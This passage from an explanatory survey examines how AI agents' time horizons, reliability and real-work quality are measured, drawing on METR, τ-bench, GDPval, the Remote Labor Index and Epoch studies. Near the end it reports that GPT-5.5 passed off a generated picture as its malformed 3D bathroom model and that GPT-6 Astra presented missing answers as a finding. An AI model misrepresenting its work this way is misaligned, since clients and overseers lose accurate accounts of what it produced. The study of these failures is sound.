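However, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while designs from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If both reports are accurate, a design can reach METR's bar even if METR's staff would not use it. The ratings show improvement, but two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify.

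### How the curve affects the result

METR's curve has only two parameters per model, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of its method, METR points out that doing better on long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes make the curve shallower, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. If an agent with a 12-hour horizon attempts a one-minute task, a slope of 0.6 implies about one failure in 300 attempts, while a slope of 1.2 implies about one in 88,000. Real agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and even a few such failures are almost impossible under the steeper curve. The fitted curve is therefore shallow, even if success on long tasks falls off steeply.

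In a later research note, METR measured this effect by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. A logistic curve with one slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version does better than METR's own on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

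METR's note gives the size of several possible corrections for recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Correct for errors in human times | About 30% lower, with 0% to 60% plausible | About 20% higher, with 0% to 50% plausible |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | Less affected |
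| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |

METR suspects that the drop in the last row mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate. Most of the difference came from a few optimisation problems, a kind of task that Claude Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. The drop could also suggest that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty overall, often a factor of two in either direction. The published intervals already include this uncertainty.

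The choice of curve matters less when the method is used only to rank models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with exponential decay, the half-life model described earlier. Both ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on its tasks and on the people who set the human times.

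### Errors in the human times

The curve treats each task's length as exact. METR estimates in a research note that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task listed at 12 hours could really take six.

If the measured human times scatter around the true ones, the longest measured times are more likely to be overestimates. An agent that completes those tasks gets credit for more human work than it did, which raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models.

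Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, but people who gave up or got the wrong answer might have needed much longer to succeed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If this correction is independent of METR's rough 30% reduction for errors in human times, applying both would change the horizons little.

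ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in the human times when calculating the horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error could have a much larger effect. If METR's professionals were all slower or all faster than typical ones by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. The reason is that a constant error multiplies every horizon by the same factor $c$:

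$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

If METR's estimates of how long people take are all wrong by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down but its slope doesn't change. For example, if people take twice as long as METR estimates, the 12-hour horizon becomes 24 hours and the 3.5-minute horizon becomes 7 minutes, but the number of doublings between them stays the same.

The doubling time would change if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may give harder tasks to stronger professionals, and has asked METR for the data to check. If the people who timed the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the shortest, the rise from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours would really be about 8.7 doublings instead of 7.7, and the true doubling time would be about 12% shorter.

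### Whether human time measures difficulty

A more basic assumption is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In their main model, the odds that AI model $j$ succeeds on task $i$ depend on its ability $\alpha_j$ and the task's difficulty $\theta_i$:

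$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

METR's method in effect makes $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be a flexible curve (a spline) that never falls. The other two terms let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

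This model and a simpler spline predicted results on unseen task families better than the logistic curve with a common slope, with lower average error on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these older models, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

The correction barely changes the general trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability $\alpha_j$ instead of the horizon and rescaled it to match METR's chart, the two sets of points almost coincided. METR's chart may therefore accurately show how fast ability has grown, even where its conversion of ability into hours is wrong.

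That conversion matters more for the future, since there could be a similar flat stretch among tasks longer than 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for agents, the horizon would jump with little real progress, whereas a steep rise in difficulty at some length would make it stall even as models kept improving. The existing data cannot show either pattern because they contain no tasks that long.

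In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss found that four models of the growth trend fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts. Even two simple exponential trends soon give very different results. A 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours in a year if it doubled every 3.6 months, but only to about 130 hours with the original seven-month doubling time.

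### Tasks that are cleaner than real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic scorer, and the agent does not have to deal with other people. Ordinary jobs often depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and imprecise goals. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. For its original paper, it labelled the tasks on 16 aspects of messiness, and agents did worse on the messier ones. Code that passes its tests can also fail a reviewer's inspection.

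Fulcrum's *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* explains how the choice of tasks can bias an agent's measured time horizon upwards. A researcher who needs tasks that take people two hours will tend to collect clean ones, because they are easier to write and score. Vague tasks can be harder for an agent even when they take people the same amount of time. For example, an agent might succeed on 90% of clean two-hour tasks and 50% of vague ones. It would score 86% on a benchmark where nine tenths of the tasks are clean, but succeed only 62% of the time in a job where three tenths are clean.

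METR replies that it found similar exponential growth on benchmarks from other domains, though the horizons at any given date were very different. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. By this account, the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 applies to tasks like those in the suite, and the horizon for another kind of work could be minutes or days.

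A critic writing in Transformer, an online publication about AI, argues that the other benchmarks are not independent support because many of their human completion times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. This is a strong objection to using the benchmarks' agreement as evidence about messy work, since a shared bias could produce the same trend in each, but it is not evidence of how fast agents are improving at that work.

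Nguyen and Fithian also cite evidence that time horizons work poorly as a measure in some domains. In METR's own study of video-understanding tasks, the time a task takes humans had little correlation with success. Another group found that human time only weakly predicted success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If an agent fails one-hour and ten-hour tasks about equally often, its time horizon means little, however carefully METR fits the curve.

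Company records of real work are a more direct test, and they show much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a general index of model capability, and METR did not measure them.

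Longer and more realistic tasks would help, but timing people on them is becoming difficult. Few professionals will spend a week on a software project without AI, and the time they took would not reflect how they normally work. Fulcrum suggests measuring the combined cost of human and AI labour instead. For example, if an engineer spends five hours at €80 an hour on the billing move and uses €60 worth of AI, the task costs €460. This measure can include several people and gives more weight to an expert's hour than a beginner's. But the same task becomes cheaper as AI improves, so Fulcrum proposes keeping a separate set of tasks and costs for each period.

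## Tests that repeat the same task many times

A time horizon averages over many runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent that completed a task once would complete it again. To measure this, researchers give the same agent the same task several times. Most of these tests use tasks far shorter than a day's work, and the results depend heavily on how researchers combine a few passes and failures into a score.

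### Estimating pass^k

In the earlier example of six successes in eight runs, the estimated pass@1 is 75%. Pass^3 is the share of groups of three runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^3 = \frac{\binom{6}{3}}{\binom{8}{3}} = \frac{20}{56} \approx 36\%$$

Cubing 75% gives 42%. That method overestimates on average, because a lucky result raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Counting groups avoids the bias if the runs are independent, since every group of three then has the same chance, $p^3$, of containing only successes. The estimate for a single task is still rough, so researchers average it over many tasks.

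They have to average last. If an agent always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on another, its mean pass@1 is also 75%, but its pass^3 is $(1 + 0.125)/2$, or 56%. For two runs, the difference has a simple form:

$$\text{mean of } p^2 = (\text{mean of } p)^2 + \text{variance of } p \text{ between tasks}$$

The shortcut of raising the mean to the power $k$ therefore works only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

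### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for agents in 2024 with τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks overall. Khanal and colleagues give its pass@1 on the retail tasks as 61%, and its pass^8 on them was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the agent completed some requests reliably and rarely completed others.

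τ²-bench followed in June 2025. As *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, it adds a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools, as in technical support, where the agent may have to talk someone through changing a setting. τ³-bench, from March 2026, adds searches through a knowledge base, spoken conversations and corrections to earlier tasks.

Scores have risen considerably since GPT-4o. In April 2026, the leaderboard site Steel ranked Step-3.5-Flash first on τ-bench with 88.2%, and listed GLM-5 at 63.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9%. GPT-5.2 simulated the customer for the last two, and results with different simulated customers are hard to compare. On τ³-bench, LLM Stats ranked Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro first in June 2026, with 72.9%.

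Leaderboards like these mostly rank models by single runs, which don't measure how consistently a model succeeds at the same task. A pass@1 of 63% is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from about 2% to 63%. Some newer competitions reward consistency, such as CAR-bench, which uses pass^3 as part of the ranking in one of its tracks.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Besides repeated success, Rabanser and colleagues tested what happens when conditions change, whether agents can detect their own failures, and how much harm the agents do. The final version of their paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

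| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps after tool faults, changes in data formats, or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both |
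| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers used 165 GAIA questions, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, was set to zero. This setting may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

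For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Other runs added faults such as timeouts to 20% of tool calls, or changed the format of dates and field names. After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

#### Outcome consistency, and a corrected formula

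If an agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

$$(2s - 1)^2$$

Outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average of a per-task score over all tasks. A task run five times scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

An earlier version of the paper used a different formula, which divided the sample variance of the runs by $s(1-s)$ and subtracted the result from 1. For five runs with mixed outcomes, that ratio is always 5/4, so the score was always −0.25, which was then raised to zero. An agent that failed once in five runs therefore got the same score as one that failed three times. Four readers reported the mistake, and the project's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction. Outcome-consistency figures from before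 the correction are too low.

The new formula gives sensible scores but has two quirks. With five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average, because some sets of runs are lopsided by chance. An agent that always fails also counts as perfectly consistent, so a weak agent can score very well.

#### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration compares stated confidence with results. The runs go into groups by confidence, and the score is

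$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b\rvert$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ runs are in group $b$, $\bar y_b$ is their success rate and $\bar c_b$ their average confidence. An agent that always claims 90% and succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.7.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Uninformative ratings score about 0.5. If the billing agent reports 80% confidence for each of ten countries and gets eight right, its ratings are perfectly calibrated but don't help an engineer find the two failures.

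### What the repeated runs found

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the combined confidence score. It excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. On the current dashboard, it ranges from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, to 0.87 for the best agent, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over two years, accuracy improved greatly but reliability improved only slightly, especially on GAIA.

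Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than the raw numbers suggest, because the two scales differ. An agent that fails five tasks in six already has a reliability score of 0.69, partly because consistent failure raises the score, so later models could gain only 0.31. The best agent achieved 58% of that possible gain in reliability and, with an accuracy of 74.6%, 70% of the possible gain in accuracy.

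Princeton University's results for GAIA give more detail. Here are three of the models:

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Chance that a success repeats on the next run | 61% | 60% | 80% |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The third row can be calculated from the first two. With five runs per task, the share of tasks on which two runs disagree is $0.625 \times (1 - C_{\text{out}})$, which is 25% for GPT-5.5. Subtracting half of that from its accuracy of 63% gives a pass^2 of 50%, which is four fifths of its accuracy. GPT-5.5 is clearly the better choice for someone who has seen an agent succeed once and wants to rely on it, even though Claude 3 Haiku scores far higher on outcome consistency.

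Consistency also depends on the kind of task. GPT-5.5's combined consistency score was 0.61 on GAIA but 0.84 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton University. The airline agent has a short list of tools, while a web search can proceed in many ways. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

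They also found that agents repeat the same mix of actions more consistently than the same order. Two runs with different mixes of actions cannot have the same order, and the score for order can never exceed the score for the mix, so only the size of the gap is informative.

#### Confidence that matches the average but misses the failures

Calibration improved greatly between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, but higher accuracy alone could have produced the change. An agent that always reported 75% confidence would score 0.38 with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.88 with GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 is better evidence of progress. It scored 0.81, whereas constant 75% confidence would have given it 0.58, so it must have reported lower confidence on these difficult questions.

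Discrimination on GAIA barely changed over the same period. The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, scored only 0.57 for discrimination, little better than chance. On the airline tasks, discrimination has generally improved, but from a very low base. Princeton University reports 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.57 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy on the airline tasks even modestly by setting aside those where their confidence was lowest. A company that sends only low-confidence results to a person for review would therefore miss many failures.

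#### Rewording, faults and rule violations

Almost all agents kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed, and many lost more when the instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but the design of the fault test may explain much of it. In the published pseudocode, the harness retries a faulty call up to three times, and these retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If the experiments used that code, an error reached the agent in only about 2% of calls.

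In the rewording test, some rewordings may change the task. In one published example, the original question is about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris directly, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found the reverse pattern on software, database and function-calling tasks. Their agents coped with reworded prompts but often changed strategy completely when the task's environment changed. These changes went further than new date formats. In one, the agent had to fetch a bug description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Agents may be less robust to environment changes than the near-perfect scores on the dashboard suggest.

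Rule violations fell sharply. Claude 3 Haiku completed 36% of the airline tasks without one, while GPT-5.2 completed 95%. The safety score is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity. GPT-5.2 violated rules in 5.1% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.625, so its score is $1 - 0.051 \times 0.625 = 0.968$. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

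### Objections to the metrics

Agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, like the two billing agents in the first section. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be reliable, since it would be consistent and could truthfully claim full confidence, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect. In *New Paper*, their post on the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

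In the same post, they acknowledge that they could be wrong about the pace. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years, but they expect progress to slow, with the step from 99% to 99.9% about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. There is little evidence for either forecast, since the scores cover only two years and two benchmarks.

Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that returns the same ideas every time is useless, and an agent that varies its approach may get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out the metrics that don't suit their purpose. This is reasonable for a company choosing an agent, but it makes the overall score a weaker measure of the field's progress, because the ranking depends on how the metrics are weighted.

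Reliability engineers have a more basic objection, which is that none of the twelve metrics measures reliability as their field defines it, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The paper responds that nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure for an agent or what range of requests it should expect, so measurement has to start before the formal theory is ready. However, a company with one well-defined job can settle both questions. The billing move, for example, has a known set of countries and a list of tests, so its owner can count failures.

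None of this addresses long runs directly. The agents had ten minutes for a GAIA question and five for an airline task.

### Repeated runs on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues made task length the main variable. Their 396 tasks cover software, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of domain and length. They ran ten open models on each task three times in each of two harnesses, and 23,392 runs were completed. In the basic harness, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

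The decline differed greatly between domains. This table uses partial credit, where 1 means that the agent completed every subtask correctly:

| Domain | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The time a task takes a person was a poor predictor of how many tool calls an agent made. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25.

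Weaker models also account for much of the drop on software tasks. On those longer than 30 minutes, Kimi K2.5 succeeded 82% of the time and four other models between 70% and 78%, but the remaining five succeeded 21% of the time or less. Results on short tasks were not a reliable guide to which models were weaker. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B had similar success rates on the shortest tasks (75% and 76%), but their rates on the longest were 55% and 34%.

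Khanal and colleagues report that success fell faster than a constant error rate predicts, which holds for some models and task lengths but not across the full range. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks. If its chance of failing were constant for each minute a task takes a human, it would succeed on about 17% of tasks 24 times as long, but it succeeded on 80% of tasks over two hours.

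Another of the paper's measures, the variance amplification factor, compares how much results vary on long and short tasks. The best models had the highest values, which the paper calls a sign of capability. Most of this pattern is arithmetic, because pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is 50%. A model that falls from 93% on short tasks to 83% on long ones therefore becomes more variable, while one that falls from 18% to 5% becomes less so. Applying the formula $p(1-p)$ to the average success rates closely reproduces most of the reported values.

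#### Why the "meltdown" measure fails

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect meltdowns, in which an agent starts to loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. They measured how evenly its last five tool calls were spread across different tools, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of the five calls that went to tool $i$. A run counts as a meltdown if $H$ rises above 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Only a few values are possible:

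| Last five calls | Entropy | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 bits | No |
| Two tools, three calls and two | 0.97 bits | No |
| Three tools, two calls, two and one | 1.52 bits | No |
| Four tools, one of them twice | 1.92 bits | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 bits | Yes |

An agent stuck on one tool scores zero on the meltdown measure, although the paper's definition of a meltdown includes looping. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again can cross the threshold while working sensibly. The measure flagged DeepSeek V3 most often, in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. These two models also had the highest partial-credit scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to the ambitious strategies of strong models, but a simpler explanation is that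 strong models use more tools.

#### Added memory

The second harness gave the agent a notepad and put its notes into every later prompt. No model scored higher with it on tasks longer than 30 minutes. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but the groups overlap, since each includes a model that lost 0.03.

Writing notes uses steps and repeating them uses tokens, and each run was limited to 120,000 input tokens. The result is a reason not to add a notepad to an agent that can already see its history. It has little bearing on the progress files described earlier, which carry work into a new context window after the old history is gone.

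The study's larger limits are that it covers only open models, several of them small, and that it runs each task only three times. Three runs are too few to show that an agent is dependable on a given task, because an agent with an 80% success rate will pass all three 51% of the time. The main results are averages of single-run success and partial credit, not pass^3, so they show how ability declines with task length better than they show how consistency declines.

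### How many runs it takes to show 99% reliability

If an agent's true success rate is 99%, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $0.99^n$. To claim at least 99% with 95% confidence, that probability has to be 5% or less:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So it takes 299 runs without a failure. A useful approximation is three divided by the failure rate one wants to rule out.

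| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to show a success rate of at least 99% from 299 to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of runs and allowed failures in advance. Even an agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of passing the strictest version, which requires 299 runs without a failure.

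Repeating the same tasks is less useful than testing new ones for predicting an agent's success on new work. Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent 130 times across 26 airline tasks. If an agent either always passes or always fails a given task, those runs contain only 26 independent results, and a perfect score would show only that its success rate is at least 89%. Even 130 independent successes would show only that the rate is at least about 98%.

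The requirement also grows with the size of the job. To have a 99% chance of moving all ten countries' billing systems correctly, the agent needs a 99.9% success rate on each, and showing that takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 50 minutes per run, the test would take more than 100 days of agent time, though many runs can happen in parallel. Few companies could afford such a test for tasks that take an agent a full day. Checking each result is usually a cheaper way to be sure.

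## Real work graded by people

In a workplace, a client, manager or code owner usually checks an agent's result and decides whether to use it. Several research groups have therefore given agents jobs drawn from real work and had people judge the results. The best scores range from zero to about 74%, partly because the tasks differ and partly because the judges apply very different standards.

### Code that passes its tests

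Researchers can run automatic tests on a piece of software and then show the same work to a human reviewer. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported problem from an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent edits the code to fix the problem, and succeeds if the edited code passes the tests. In a real project, the change would go to a maintainer as a "pull request", and the maintainer would decide whether to merge it into the shared code.

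In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They accepted each one or asked for changes and gave the main reason. According to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, their acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test score. They would not have merged about half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

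Some of the code failed to fix the problem, some broke other code, and some was of poor quality. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The tests had missed these errors.

Maintainers also ask for changes to code written by people, so METR had them judge human-written pull requests for comparison. If they accepted 80% of the human pull requests and 40% of the agents', for example, the agents' rate relative to people would be 50%. Even with an adjustment of this kind, agents achieved only about half of what the benchmark suggested. But maintainers who request changes may still accept the code later, and a human developer would normally revise it and submit it again.

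METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. The 2026 study also suggests that maintainer acceptance is improving more slowly than benchmark scores, although the evidence for this is weaker.

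### Winning a comparison with a professional

Most office work has no automatic tests. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, instead compares an agent's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one made by a professional. It has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, and OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in total. Professionals from the same field judge the two versions without knowing who made them, and rate the agent's version as better, equally good or worse.

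In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best and won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports. In later results, the top model reached about 74%. A score of 50% may look like equality with a human expert, but ties count in the agent's favour. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, an agent that is exactly as good as the professionals scores

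$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

If 20% of the comparisons are ties, equality is therefore a score of 60%. The early score of 47.6% was below equality whatever the share of ties, while 74% is above it unless nearly half of the comparisons are ties.

Claude Opus 4.1's win rate also varied widely with the format of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports a rate of 14% on plain text but 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. Attractive formatting may have influenced the judges, though tasks that call for plain text may also differ in other ways.

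An agent that wins these comparisons has produced a good document from a clear brief, after somebody else decided what the document should contain and gathered the files. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), high scores on GDPval and similar benchmarks would not imply that agents can do a whole job, mainly because the tasks are self-contained. For example, an agent might write a better plan for the billing move than an engineer given the same brief. But to finish the move, it would also have to discover the Swiss system's undocumented refund rule, get the contract approved and fix whatever breaks after the switch.

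In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and trading, in which they expect the most advanced models to be worth their price. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November 2026 despite weak results in software engineering. Because GDPx leaves out fields such as government and real estate, its scores are a poor guide to how well models perform across the whole economy.

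### Acceptance by a client

The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests agents on complete freelance projects. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which together took over 6,000 hours of professional work and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product, such as an animated advertisement or a set of floor plans. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

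At the launch, the agent Manus had the highest score, 2.5%. The United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after these results.

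The increase came partly from better models and partly from a better harness. Agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Claude Fable 5, which costs more per token, and $50 for the others. The Center for AI Safety found the reviewer especially useful but did not publish a comparison of results with and without it.

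Some of the failed work looks finished. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone. Claude Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were still crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show the 3D model.

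The agents' success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that took professionals longer, so METR's time horizon would be meaningless for this mix of work. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

Upwork, a freelance marketplace, measured whether agents' work was acceptable without comparing it with a rival version. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes Upwork's test of 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to the client's satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical. An agent that missed a critical criterion failed the job, however well it did on the optional ones.

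### The standard for an employee

An employer judges a worker's product, as a freelance client does, but also expects the worker to understand the organisation's methods and choose sensible approaches. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work by the employer's standard. In the October 2026 round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

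Epoch graded the results with a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The next round, in November, included newer versions of both models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

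An agent can have a high average score and still produce no acceptable result, because a task is complete only when every requirement is met. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and an agent has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 20 is $0.82^{20}$, or about 2%. Over 11 such tasks, it has an 81% chance of completing none. Failures can also concentrate in the hardest items. If every 20-item rubric has one item that requires good judgement, and the agent fails only that item each time, it could score 95% on every task without completing any.

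The two rounds found similar faults:

- Agents misread their own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.
- They proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments, and often reused existing ideas.
- They had trouble selecting what mattered. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed too much into a chart, and models in the November round struggled to pick out key findings.
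- They relied on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work.

The choice of tasks makes the total failure look slightly worse than it was. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If an organisation keeps removing tasks that agents can do from its evaluations, agents will keep failing most of the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the organisation's work.

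### The same work under different standards

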